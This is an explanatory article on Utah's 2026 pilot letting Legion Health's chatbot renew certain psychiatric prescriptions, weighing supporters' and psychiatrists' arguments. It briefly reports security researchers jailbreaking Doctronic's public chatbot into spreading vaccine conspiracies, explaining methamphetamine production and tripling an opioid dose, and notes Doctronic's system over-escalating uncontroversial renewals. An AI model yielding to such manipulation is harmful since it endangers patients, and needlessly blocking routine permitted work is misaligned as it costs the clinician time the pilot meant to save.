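# The debate over letting an AI chatbot renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah

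## What Utah authorised and when

In March 2026 the US state of Utah signed an agreement with Legion Health, which runs an online psychiatric clinic. The agreement lets Legion's AI chatbot renew certain psychiatric prescriptions, most of them for antidepressants. After a first trial stage, renewals can go to the pharmacy without a clinician approving each one first. Utah had signed one similar agreement before, for general medicine. No other state had given an AI system this kind of authority in any field.

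In April, state officials and Legion argued that patients would get their drugs sooner and more cheaply, and that clinicians would have more time for people with harder problems. Psychiatrists answered that some patients would stay on drugs they no longer needed, that the system needed much more testing, and that people who already have a prescription are not the ones who struggle to find care. As of 2 December 2026, Legion had still not launched the service.

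### Renewals, refills and new prescriptions

Doctors usually prescribe a long-term drug in a fixed supply, such as 30 tablets with five refills. The pharmacy dispenses that supply month by month, and each dispensing is, strictly speaking, a refill. When the last refill has run out, the patient needs a new authorisation to continue the same drug at the same dose. This is a renewal, and Utah has agreed to let an AI system do it. State officials, the company and most reporters also call it a refill, which makes it sound more clerical than it is. A renewal requires a judgement that the drug still suits the patient and that nothing since the last visit has made it dangerous or pointless.

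Legion's system may not diagnose a patient, choose a drug or set a dose, as a clinician does for a new prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, limits the system to existing drugs at existing doses. Even a patient who wants to halve the dose of a drug she already takes has to see a person.

Legion has described its permission more grandly. *Legion Health*, a page on the website of its investor Y Combinator, describes the company as the first with authority "to let AI prescribe psychiatric medications". The system will not choose treatments, as "prescribe" usually implies, but the word fits better in its legal sense because each renewal is a valid order to a pharmacist. Each order will carry a physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states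 that a licensed physician approves every renewal "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". After the early review stages, the physician named on an order may therefore never have looked at the renewal request.

### What the state relaxed

The Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (Office of AI Policy) in May 2024, inside the state's Department of Commerce. Its main programme is the AI Learning Laboratory, or sandbox, which the Utah Legislature (2024) defined as an "analysis and research program". A company whose AI product conflicts with a state rule can apply there for a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes or sets aside a named rule for that company and product, for a limited time and on set conditions. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement, and neither body can change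 the rule for everyone else. For Legion, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's clinicians.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of its agreement with Legion, the Division gives up certain enforcement actions over only one practice, the use of AI to authorise renewals by telehealth. The rest of the law is unchanged. Health privacy rules and the standards for licensed clinicians still apply, the federal Food and Drug Administration keeps its authority over medical products and software, and an injured patient can still go to court. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

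An agreement is not legally an endorsement, as officials repeat, but that description understates what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must decide before signing one. According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, an applicant must show that it has the technical skill to run the product, the money to meet its obligations, and a workable plan for monitoring and reducing the risks. The size and length of the test must match those risks, and the applicant must satisfy the office that the likely benefits to consumers outweigh the risks of adjusting the rule. Utah has therefore judged Legion's chatbot worth trying on patients, though it has not vouched for it. The state says it will use evidence from the trial to decide whether to change the rule permanently and what a new rule should contain.

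Doctronic was the first company to take this route with prescriptions. Its AI system may renew nearly 200 common drugs for conditions from asthma to high blood pressure. In a news release of 6 January 2026, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce presented the pilot as the country's first state-approved programme of its kind.

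### Legion and its list of drugs

Three former Princeton roommates founded Legion in 2021: Yash Patel, now its chief executive; Arthur MacWaters, its president; and Daniel Wilson, who runs its technology. The company is based in San Francisco and built its clinic in Texas, where human psychiatrists work alongside software that handles records, scheduling, insurance and pharmacies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that Legion had treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas by December 2026. Those patients can't use the new service in Texas because the agreement covers only Utah residents who are physically in Utah at the time. Many of the first users will therefore probably arrive with prescriptions from outside Legion.

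The system may renew only the drugs on a short list, called the formulary. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), which draws on the text of the agreement, gives the fullest published version. Five of the drugs are SSRIs, the class of antidepressant that doctors most often try first: fluoxetine (sold as Prozac), sertraline (Zoloft), escitalopram, citalopram and paroxetine. Three are SNRIs, a related class that acts on noradrenaline as well as serotonin: extended-release venlafaxine, desvenlafaxine and duloxetine. The other five are bupropion, mirtazapine and trazodone, which are antidepressants that work in other ways, and buspirone and hydroxyzine, which doctors give for anxiety. The pilot uses all of them as maintenance medications, which patients take over a long period to keep a condition under control.

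That makes thirteen drugs, but Hart counted 15 in *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*, an April 2026 article for The Verge. Most of the difference probably comes from how the drugs were counted. Bupropion comes in two slow-release forms, SR and XL, and counting them separately brings the total to 14. The last entry is either a drug that TechRepublic left out (its list begins with the word "including") or a second form of one already listed. The two reports together best support a list of thirteen named drugs with 14 or 15 entries.

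A larger discrepancy appeared in December. Pennic (2026), in *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform*, listed the pilot's drugs as "specifically" fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, extended-release venlafaxine and duloxetine. Pennic reports no change to the agreement, so the five may be examples, or Legion may intend to start with a shorter list than Utah allowed.

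The system may not renew any controlled substance, a drug whose supply the law restricts because people can misuse it. This excludes benzodiazepines, which are fast-acting anxiety drugs that can cause dependence, and many drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The agreement also excludes sleeping pills, antipsychotics, the mood stabilisers lithium and valproate, and any drug that needs a new blood test or heart tracing before it can be safely renewed. Most people in treatment for schizophrenia or bipolar disorder take at least one of these drugs. The office says it is less willing to test a product the more severe the harm from a wrong answer would be and the harder that harm would be to undo.

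### Who qualifies

Patients must already have a clinician's prescription for one of the listed drugs and be stable on it. According to Hart, this excludes anyone whose dose or medication has recently changed and anyone hospitalised for psychiatric reasons in the past year. Hart does not say how many weeks "recently" covers, which matters because clinicians most want to hear from patients in the first weeks after a dose change.

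A patient cannot renew through the chatbot indefinitely. According to Hart, she must consult a clinician within six months, or after ten refills if that comes sooner. Few patients will reach ten refills first, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applies its refill limits to each medication separately. A patient would have to refill the same drug about every 18 days to reach ten within six months. With the usual 30-day supply she would need about six refills in that time, and with a 90-day supply two. Nearly everyone will therefore need a visit twice a year. The visit can be in person or by telehealth, with any clinician licensed in Utah, not necessarily the one who first chose the drug.

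### One request, start to finish

Suppose a 41-year-old woman in a small town in eastern Utah has taken 100 mg of sertraline a day for two years. Her family doctor prescribed it and saw her four months ago. She feels well, but she has ten tablets left and no refills, and the next free appointment is several weeks away. According to the latest reports, no real patient has yet asked the chatbot for such a renewal, but the published rules are detailed enough to work out how her request would be handled.

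The patient signs up for Legion's service, which the company has advertised at $19 a month. She is first told that she is dealing with generative AI, and she has to opt in. Next she proves her identity. Pennic describes a check of government identification and a biometric selfie, which software compares with the photograph on the document. Then she proves that the prescription exists, for instance by photographing the label on her pill bottle. This check also gives Legion the prescribing doctor's name, which it can give to a pharmacist who asks.

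The clinical part comes next and consists of questions about her symptoms, any side effects and whether the sertraline still works, as well as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe reactions and pregnancy. Legion's founders describe this as a focused review "grounded in medication and chart context", and MacWaters told Hart that the process "does not rely on a single self-reported answer to unlock treatment". It is less clear how much of a chart Legion would hold for a woman whose records are in her family doctor's office. In her case, the system may have to rely mostly on the label, the identity check and her own answers.

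The patient's answers raise no concern, so the system approves a renewal of sertraline at 100 mg. If hers is among the first 250 requests, a clinician checks it before it reaches the pharmacy. Later requests go straight to the pharmacy, and a clinician checks them afterwards, at first every case and then a sample. The pharmacist receives an order with a physician's name on it, much like any other. A pharmacist who has doubts can send the request back to a clinician through a direct line that Legion must provide. The state expects the whole request to take minutes for the patient.

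### What sends a request to a human

A single different answer would take her request off this path. The agreement uses "escalation" to mean handing a case from the AI system to a clinician. The triggers below combine those that TechRepublic, Pennic and the state have published, and the examples are illustrative.

| What the system learns | Trigger |
|---|---|
| She has thought about hurting or killing herself | Suicidality or self-harm |
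| She has slept three hours a night all week and feels full of energy | Signs of mania or its milder form, hypomania |
| She is pregnant | Change in pregnancy status |
| She has had a severe reaction to the drug | Severe adverse effect |
| Her low mood has returned, or the tablets no longer seem to help | Worsening symptoms or loss of effect |
| The label carries another person's name, or a dose of 50 mg | Mismatch of identity or prescription |
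| She would rather deal with a person | Patient's request, with no reason needed |
| The pharmacist is uneasy about the order | Pharmacist's request |

Mania is on the list because antidepressants can trigger it in people with bipolar disorder, including those who do not yet know they have it. Requests outside the chatbot's remit also go to a clinician. If the woman asked to lower her dose to 50 mg, or to switch to another drug because sertraline upset her stomach, the chatbot would have to refer her, however mild the problem.

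Published accounts differ on how fast a clinician would respond. On its pilot page, the state promises "immediate review by a licensed clinician" for any sign of risk. TechRepublic, working from the agreement, reports that urgent cases should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, so a request made on a Friday afternoon could wait until the middle of the following week. A clinician might open the case later still, because the deadline covers only its arrival in the queue. The system may well stop a risky renewal at once, but a patient who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts also needs a quick human reply. On TechRepublic's account, the agreement allows far longer for that reply than "immediate" suggests.

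### From signature to December

Legion and the state signed their agreement in mid-March 2026. The company announced it first, and its founders give a New York Post article of 27 March as their press launch. The state posted the agreement around 1 April. Hart then reported that the service would start in April, although only a waiting list was open. Legion's website was advertising availability "nationwide 2026".

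Much of the coverage implied that the service was already running. Hart's headline described chatbots as prescribing "now", and TechRepublic's headline on 8 April used the present tense for Utah letting one renew prescriptions. Legion's founders wrote on Y Combinator's site that their AI could for the first time carry out "a real clinical workflow in production". The service did not launch in April, or during the summer or autumn. On 2 December Constantin reported that Legion had raised $17 million and planned to start the Utah pilot by the end of the year. Pennic's article two days later describes the pilot's rules at length but mentions no launch date or completed renewals.

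The delay matters because the agreement lasts only 12 months. The sister agreement with Doctronic is the best guide to whether those months run from signing or from the first patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) starts the period on the date of signing. The state has counted Doctronic's year from October 2025, although the service only went live around the turn of the year. If Legion's contract follows the same pattern, as seems likely, it expires in mid-March 2027. On 2 December, about three and a half months were left. A launch in the last days of December would leave about eleven weeks for Legion to attract and process the 1,250 requests needed just to complete the two stages of closest review.

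Utah law lets the office grant a company up to two 12-month extensions on request, which could carry Legion's pilot to March 2029. The office has said that any continuation of Doctronic's pilot would require its approval. On the present schedule, Legion would have at most a few weeks of results when it requested an extension.

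## The case for AI renewals

Supporters have no results from Legion, so they argue from how prescribing works today. They say hundreds of thousands of Utahns cannot get adequate mental-health care, while the state's clinicians spend part of their time renewing prescriptions for people who are doing well. These renewals are frequent and often late. They also take little judgement when the patient is stable and the drug is fairly safe, so supporters argue that software could handle them. Patients would then miss fewer doses, and clinicians would have more time for the seriously ill. Nobody can be sure of this in advance, so supporters want a limited trial under close supervision.

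State officials have publicly made every part of this argument. Legion's founders, who stand to profit if it succeeds, have made most of it. Independent support comes mainly from doctors and think tanks who wrote about Doctronic's pilot in the first three months of 2026. Their reasoning partly applies to Legion because Doctronic's list already includes treatments for depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. But they were discussing a general medical service, not one built for psychiatric patients.

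### Shortage and delay

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy bases its case on the shortage, which it says leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to behavioural healthcare. It presents Legion's pilot as a targeted response, in contrast to Doctronic's broader effort to relieve primary care. MacWaters told Hart that the service was "critical to expand access" for people in shortage areas. Trump administration officials who cite the shortage of rural doctors have also backed Utah's refill pilot, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in beSpacific's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* (2026).

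The supporters' argument from the shortage of clinicians depends on renewals being both common and troublesome. The office calls them "high-volume and high-friction". The Utah Department of Commerce said in its January news release on Doctronic that renewals make up roughly 80% of medication activity. The release gives no source and does not define "medication activity". If the figure includes the monthly refills that a pharmacy dispenses on an existing authorisation, much of that 80% never reaches a clinician.

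Legion's founders write on Y Combinator's site that a patient whose drug already works may still have to book a visit, pay for it and follow up with the pharmacy. They blame a model of care built around "scarce clinician minutes". In their view, good mental-health care is continuous rather than limited to isolated appointments. An always-open service could handle a patient's routine requests at once and bring in a clinician when something changed. By this reasoning, the chatbot might improve on the present system even for a patient who has a good psychiatrist, because it could ask about her symptoms between visits.

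### Where the "weeks" come from

Utah has not said how long patients wait for a renewal. In its first account of the Legion pilot, the state mentions only friction, and in a later one its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that refills "can be slow and time-consuming". Legion's founders say, without citing a source, that stable patients can wait "days or weeks". That range is very wide. A patient with ten tablets left can wait three days for a renewal but would run out of her drug if it took three weeks.

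By April, some coverage omitted the shorter end of that range. Fox News opened its article on the pilot by addressing readers who had "waited weeks just to renew a mental health prescription". Its summary of the supporters' case later said that wait times for mental-health care in general "can stretch for weeks". The article attributes neither statement to a source. Fox News asked Legion for comment but received no reply before its deadline.

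Doctronic's co-founders, who have a financial interest in AI renewals, were describing delays for patients before Legion's pilot. Adam Oskowitz, a vascular surgeon, said in January that patients were waiting weeks for an appointment to renew drugs they had taken for years, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026). In March, Matt Pavelle spoke of patients "running out of medication and waiting days for a refill", according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).

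Two figures have appeared alongside these claims, but they measure waits for appointments or services, not for renewals. *Utah Becomes the First State to Let AI Handle Prescription Refills*, a post on Doctronic's blog, puts the average wait to see a primary care doctor at 26 days nationally. Medical Economics (2026) described the same figure as the wait for a new-patient appointment in major cities. Pennic reported in December that the national average wait for behavioural health services is close to seven weeks. A woman renewing her sertraline usually has a prescriber already and may only need to send a message. If her doctor has retired or insists on a visit first, she could face the same wait as everyone else. None of the supporters gives a figure for how often that happens.

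MacWaters has since said, in a statement quoted by Constantin, that a routine refill should be "seamless and nearly instantaneous" when a medication is working well, but he did not say how long the current delay is.

### How much judgement a renewal takes

Some doctors with no declared stake in either company agree that renewals are a suitable task for software. Ben White, a neuroradiologist writing about Doctronic in *The Refill Machine*, argued that a human has already made the difficult decision by choosing the drug, and the patient has taken it and wants more. The software, he said, only has to check for changes since then, such as a new medicine that interacts with the old one, and it can pass unclear cases to a person. He called this "low-hanging fruit", much easier than deciding from scratch how to treat someone.

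N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he did not consider the task "necessarily a risky or even impressive" one. An article reproduced in Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* (2026) urges readers to be wary of Utah's experiment, yet accepts that refilling stable, long-term medications is less risky than diagnosis or surgery and is "ripe for automation". Legion's agreement limits the task further with a short formulary and rules on who counts as stable.

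White also wrote that many refill requests already appear in a doctor's electronic records and need only a button press. This supports the claim that renewals take little judgement, but it seems to weaken the claim that they are slow. Supporters can answer that the delay comes from the queue rather than the task. A decision that takes ten seconds may wait four days in a busy doctor's inbox, and a chatbot has no such backlog. That answer is reasonable, but its strength depends on how long the queue is, and nobody has supplied that figure.

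### Missed doses and clinicians' time

Supporters expect faster renewals to help patients directly. Someone who runs out of antidepressants may have discontinuation symptoms, the physical or mental effects of stopping the drug, and their depression may return if the gap is longer. The Office of AI Policy argues that prompt renewals prevent "avoidable mental health deterioration". Downing said he was excited by anything that stops people "falling off their chronic meds because they can't get an appointment". He was less keen on people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes, getting the software while wealthier patients keep their doctors.

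Failure to take medicines as prescribed leads to large avoidable medical costs, and Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that the inability to get a renewal "is thought to account for about 30%" of these costs. The article names no study behind the estimate. The Next Web repeated the figure in April but described it as a share of all missed medication, not of costs. Neither version is specific to psychiatric drugs.

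The effect on clinicians matters even more to the state's case. Legion's users must already have a prescription, so Utahns with no clinician can benefit only indirectly, if the time saved on renewals goes to them. The office expects this to happen, saying automation would let clinicians concentrate on "more complex, higher-risk patient needs" and so widen access across the state. Zach Boyd, the office's director, made a similar point about Doctronic in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026), calling refills interesting both as a public health problem and as a way to use the healthcare workforce efficiently. Oskowitz goes much further and imagines doctors each managing thousands more patients than they can today, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

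In the same July article, Boyd said that Doctronic's system had so far been overly cautious and had often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. This is reassuring to a supporter, since the system seems to err on the safe side, but every needless escalation takes some of the clinician time that automation was supposed to save.

Legion's founders describe the savings differently to investors. On Y Combinator's site, they say their authorisation lets them collapse healthcare's "clinical labor costs" as well as its administrative ones. In the state's account, clinicians move to harder cases, whereas the founders describe a company that needs fewer clinician hours for the same amount of care. Both could happen, since in a state with too few psychiatrists, a clinic that can treat each patient more cheaply may treat more of them. But the published terms don't require Legion to use the saved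 hours that way, and White warned that clinics make part of their money from quick refill visits because much of their other work is underpaid.

### MacWaters on safety

MacWaters responded to worries about safety by telling Hart that "risks exist in any remote care model, whether AI-assisted or fully human ...". A psychiatrist on a video call can also miss a side effect, and her patients can hide things from her. On this view, critics would need to show that the chatbot makes more mistakes, or worse ones, than occur in the remote care patients get now.

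He also argued that no single self-reported answer is enough to get a renewal, citing the restrictions on drugs and patients, the AI's own safety screens, the pharmacist's involvement and the option of escalation. A dangerous renewal would have to get past all of these. But some of these protections depend more than others on what the patient says. If a patient concealed a symptom throughout, the restrictions on drugs would still limit the harm and the pharmacist might notice something odd, but the screening questions would probably not catch it.

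MacWaters's claim is more modest than that of Oskowitz, whom White quotes as predicting that Doctronic would be "infinitely safer than a human doctor". MacWaters needs only to show that the chatbot is about as safe as a clinician working remotely. Axios' *Future of Health Care* gives another argument for letting AI take on such work, which is that many Americans have no access to licensed professionals. That argument fits Legion's pilot less well, because everyone who qualifies has seen a clinician at least once.

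### Learning by supervised trial

In arguing for a trial, Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive in March that regulation moves slowly and that regulators are in real danger of getting "stuck". He wanted companies to be able to proceed without waiting years for the state to decide, while the state still managed the risks to the public. Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the Doctronic pilot would show where AI can be used responsibly in "low-risk interactions in medicine" and would help bring down costs.

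Hodan Omaar (2026) makes the fullest version of this argument in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. She argues that a general ban would block carefully tested tools along with careless ones. A supervised trial lets developers show that a good tool works, and lets regulators see where problems occur before they write permanent rules. It also settles in advance who is responsible if a patient is harmed. Omaar adds that a trial can show which steps in an ordinary renewal protect patients and which only cause delay. Legion's pilot could produce such evidence. If the clinicians reviewing its early requests almost never disagreed with the software, supporters could argue that a doctor's signature adds little to a routine renewal.

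The Foundation for American Innovation also makes a political argument for waivers in *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026). Established interest groups can lobby against reforms one at a time, and a legislature can get around them by giving a new agency the power to grant waivers. The foundation acknowledges that waivers for single companies invite favouritism and involve a lot of paperwork, so it wants performance standards to replace them as data come in.

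Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Cicero has its own interests, since its founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the AI software company Palantir, and several states' bills to license AI medical services follow the institute's template. The Next Web agreed that physicians' groups are "not always disinterested", but said their worry about safeguards could still be right.

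Supporters also stress that the state can stop a trial that goes badly. In April the Medical Licensing Board, a body made up mostly of physicians that advises Utah on licensing, asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Office of AI Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing refused. According to News From The States, they said that a practitioner was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the AI office could change or cancel the programme if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state has also promised to publish what it learns from Doctronic about delays, missed medication, safety and cost.

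### A trial without an endorsement

The state says that signing an agreement "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of a company's technology. On 21 April, the two agencies defended their neutrality in a letter to the board, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* quotes them as denying any motivation "other than determining the best public policy for Utahns".

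This neutrality matters to the argument for a trial, because a good result will persuade sceptics only if they believe the state would have accepted a bad one. Officials have not always sounded neutral. In the January release, they announced a "groundbreaking partnership" and said the effort aimed "to demonstrate that safe, well-regulated AI can improve adherence", which is what a trial would have to test. The state's page on Legion carries the heading "Safer Care", though the service has yet to treat anyone. Legion's founders tell investors and prospective customers that they have "approval to let AI provide actual medical care", and list "regulatory trust" among the things that will help one company win the market.

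## The case against AI renewals, and for more caution

Critics argue that the chatbot offers too little benefit to justify its risks. Legion's pilot is open only to stable patients who already have a prescription, and the present system serves these patients better than it serves most others. Faster renewals would help them only a little, and they would lose an occasion when a trained person might notice that the drug no longer suits them. For so small a benefit, the chatbot would have to be very safe to be worth using, and nobody has yet shown that it is.

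Two psychiatrists made most of this argument in interviews with Hart in April. Brent Kious is a professor at the University of Utah School of Medicine. John Torous is a professor at Harvard Medical School and directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Who gains from a faster renewal

Kious thought the advantages of an AI refill system "may be overstated". He suspected it would not improve access for the people most in need of care, because its users must already be on a treatment plan. Users have to photograph their pill bottle, so the system can't help a Utahn who has never managed to see a psychiatrist.

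The state replies that clinicians will have more time for such people once software takes over the renewals. That would be true only if renewals take up much of their time now, and Kious's account of ordinary practice suggests they don't. He said most psychiatrists are probably "happy to refill prescriptions for free and without an appointment" for established patients, unless they are worried about the patient or the drug carries a meaningful risk. Hart points out that Legion's chatbot may not handle those cases. On this account, the company would charge $19 a month for something many patients already get free, and would not handle the renewals that do require a visit.

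But Kious qualified his statement with "probably", and he was talking about psychiatrists. The woman in eastern Utah gets her sertraline from a family doctor, who may be slower to renew it or may insist on seeing her.

### Over-treatment without a malfunction

Kious also suggested that automation could contribute to an "epidemic of over-treatment" in psychiatry, in which patients continue a drug after its likely benefit no longer outweighs its harms. This could happen even if the software worked as designed. For example, a patient who has felt well for two years on sertraline might tell the chatbot that the drug still works and causes no side effects. The system would correctly renew it under its rules, without assessing whether she would now be well without it.

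Torous also said that some people benefit from staying on psychiatric drugs for a long time, while others may do better on less or none, and that telling them apart takes "more active management, changes, and careful consideration". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised the same worry about Doctronic.

Legion's six-month rule partly addresses this, since a clinician can bring up stopping the drug at that visit, but it doesn't require the clinician to do so. Visits also have uses beyond the prescription. Michelle Mello, who teaches health law at Stanford, has warned that patients who renew through Doctronic lose a chance for preventive care, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

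### What the chatbot would not see

Torous's main doubt was whether any AI system today can understand "the unique context and factors" behind a person's medication plan. He told Hart that prescribing involves more than checking for drug interactions. A woman who has just separated from her husband and begun drinking in the evenings, for instance, might truthfully report that her mood is steady and she is tolerating her tablets well, but her doctor would still want to see her.

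Kious described more ordinary failures. The chatbot may not ask the right question. The patient may not recognise a side effect, may answer wrongly by mistake, or may give the answers she thinks will get her tablets sooner. He accepted that much of psychiatry relies on what patients report about themselves, which is close to MacWaters's argument that all remote care carries risk. But Kious said a clinician usually has other information. When he sees patients, he notices what they leave out and how they present themselves.

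He also thought that a chatbot would make it easier for patients to adjust their answers until they got the result they wanted. Changing an answer on a screen is much less awkward than taking back what one has just told a doctor about having suicidal thoughts. How serious this problem is would depend on whether Legion's system lets patients start over and whether it keeps their earlier answers.

Torous also spoke of more overt dangers. Hart reports that security researchers got Doctronic's system to spread vaccine conspiracy theories, explain how to make methamphetamine and triple a patient's opioid dose. These results are limited evidence about the Utah pilots. The researchers used Doctronic's public chatbot, and the Utah version has some separate safeguards, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Neither pilot allows the renewal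 of controlled substances, which include opioids. Still, the researchers got a medical chatbot to break its rules, and Legion's pilot depends on a chatbot following its own.

Torous's advice to patients was "I would personally avoid it for now". He added that anyone with a treatment plan that works should probably stick with the clinician who provides it.

### Unsafe, unproven or unnecessary

Critics raise at least three separate objections, which press accounts tend to present as one. Critics who call the service unsafe expect it to harm patients more than their present care does. Those who call it unproven say that nobody yet knows whether it will. Those who call it unnecessary think it would do little good even if it worked perfectly.

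Kious told Hart that AI renewal "could be safe in principle, but it all depends on the details". He objected that outsiders can't see how such systems work ("It feels a bit like alchemy right now") and said patients deserve "greater transparency, more science, and more rigorous testing" before anyone asks them to use one. He also doubted the benefits, and safety tests would not resolve that doubt.

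Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania is mainly concerned with proof. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) urged wariness about the state's experiment. But he and other experts told the Associated Press in July that they do not oppose AI prescribing. They want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and sit tests for years before getting a licence. Torous comes closest to calling the service unsafe, because he doubts that today's AI can do the task at all, though he said "for now".

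These objections need different answers. Supporters can tell those who call the service unproven that a supervised trial is the way to get evidence. Kious wanted the system tested before patients use it, and the clinicians' checks in the pilot's first stage partly do this. But a trial persuades people only if they trust whoever reports the results. Stanford FSI, summarising Mello's view of Doctronic, noted that there was little information on how well the system performs and no plan for an independent evaluation after deployment. Mello did not want to dismiss the Doctronic pilot, which she said deserved "thoughtful analysis".

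Some research supports Kious's remark about details. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* cites work from Stanford's business school in which a customised AI system cut near-misses with prescriptions in a pharmacy by about 33%, but only with tight limits on its task and a human check when the drugs were dispensed. Without those conditions, broader AI models had error rates 50% to 400% higher than existing systems. The study concerned pharmacy work, not the decision to continue a drug, so it can't be used to predict how Legion's chatbot would perform. It does suggest that the safety of AI for prescriptions depends on the specific task and safeguards.

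Mello also worries about what could follow a successful pilot. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she says that people agree to one use of AI in healthcare and "pretty quickly" end up with far more than they had planned. The article cites Legion's agreement, signed within months of Doctronic's launch, as a sign of how fast this is happening. Legion's leaders have also talked about expansion. Patel has called the pilot "the beginning of something much bigger than refills", and MacWaters has suggested that the service will be in every state "very very quickly". A critic could therefore accept every drug on Legion's list and still object to the pilot because of where it may lead.

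### What the American Psychiatric Association asks for

The American Psychiatric Association, the largest body of psychiatrists in the world, is less hostile to AI prescribing than the April headlines might suggest. Its *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026), updated on 26 March, defines AI prescribing as any situation in which an AI system "participates in, or autonomously performs," decisions about medication. This covers both software whose suggestions a physician reviews and software that renews prescriptions alone. Legion's pilot would move from the first kind to the second.

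The association wants policymakers to do five things:

- require human oversight for "higher-risk prescribing decisions"
- have independent clinical validation carried out before widespread deployment
- make training data and the system's performance more transparent
- clarify who is liable when AI contributes to a medical error
- keep monitoring systems after they enter use

The association says that "carefully designed pilot programs can play an important role", and it neither opposes autonomous renewal outright nor asks for a clinician to sign off on every renewal. But it doesn't define "higher-risk", so it is unclear whether renewing sertraline for a stable patient would need a human. The association also cites its 2024 position that AI should support clinicians' judgement and not replace it. A strict reading of that position would rule out the later stages of Legion's pilot.

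Its concerns about psychiatry overlap with Torous's. Psychiatric prescribing depends on mood, thinking and social circumstances, which questionnaires capture poorly, and on small changes that a clinician who knows the patient may notice. Many of its examples are difficult cases, such as telling bipolar disorder from borderline personality disorder or managing several drugs in someone who also misuses substances. Legion's formulary excludes many such patients, but it would not exclude someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder who takes only an antidepressant.

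The page discusses Utah's experiments without naming Legion, whose press launch came a day later. The American Medical Association, which represents physicians generally, has taken a harder line. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune in January, when only Doctronic's pilot was public, that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*, the association asks for a ban on chatbots diagnosing or treating mental illness "without appropriate regulatory review". Continuing an antidepressant is surely treatment. It is less clear whether a contract with Utah's Department of Commerce counts as appropriate review, but the association wants Congress to direct federal agencies to set the framework.

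### Pharmacists

Pharmacists would receive the chatbot's orders, and two of them gave their views in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). One of them, Mohamed Jalloh, who sits on the magazine's advisory board, said he appreciated the attempt to streamline access to medication but that it "would not be prudent" to let AI authorise renewals, especially in mental health. He said that psychiatric drugs may need adjusting after a sudden event in someone's life, and that a bot was unlikely to handle that.

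David Nau, a professor of pharmacy at Ohio Northern University, was not surprised by the pilot but raised practical problems. Many patients learn that they have run out of refills only when the pharmacy tells them, and the pharmacy may then contact their usual doctor, as it does now. If a patient does use the AI service, her doctor will not know about the renewal unless he looks for it. Nau also hoped that pharmacists would get at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as a system with less information about the patient. Pharmacists can see every drug they dispense to her and can take her blood pressure. His example was lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug in Doctronic's part of the experiment, but blood pressure also matters for venlafaxine, which is on Legion's list and can raise it.

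Nau's proposal is awkward for both camps because it accepts that some renewals could bypass the doctor but offers a way to do this without a chatbot. Neither man's comments can be read as a verdict on Legion alone, because the article describes the two pilots as one, combining Doctronic's list of nearly 200 drugs with Legion's psychiatric purpose. In July, Pharmacy Times (2026) said that pharmacists might play a critical role in checking AI recommendations and that wider adoption would need stronger evidence.

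### Two interviews, many articles

The published criticism of Legion comes from fewer psychiatrists than the coverage suggests. Hart's subheading said that "some psychiatrists" were asking what problem the service solved, and the article quoted two. Fox News then reported that "many psychiatrists" were unconvinced, but it named only Kious. The views it attributed to him match his interview with Hart, and it gave no source for them. PYMNTS repeated Kious's remarks and credited The Verge. Futurism and the South Korean outlet Digital Today cited both of the psychiatrists Hart had quoted.

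Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds* (2026), which relied on The Verge, misreported who must have written the original prescription. It said a "human psychiatrist", but Hart had said "clinician". The difference is large because requiring a psychiatrist would exclude anyone whose family doctor prescribed their antidepressant.

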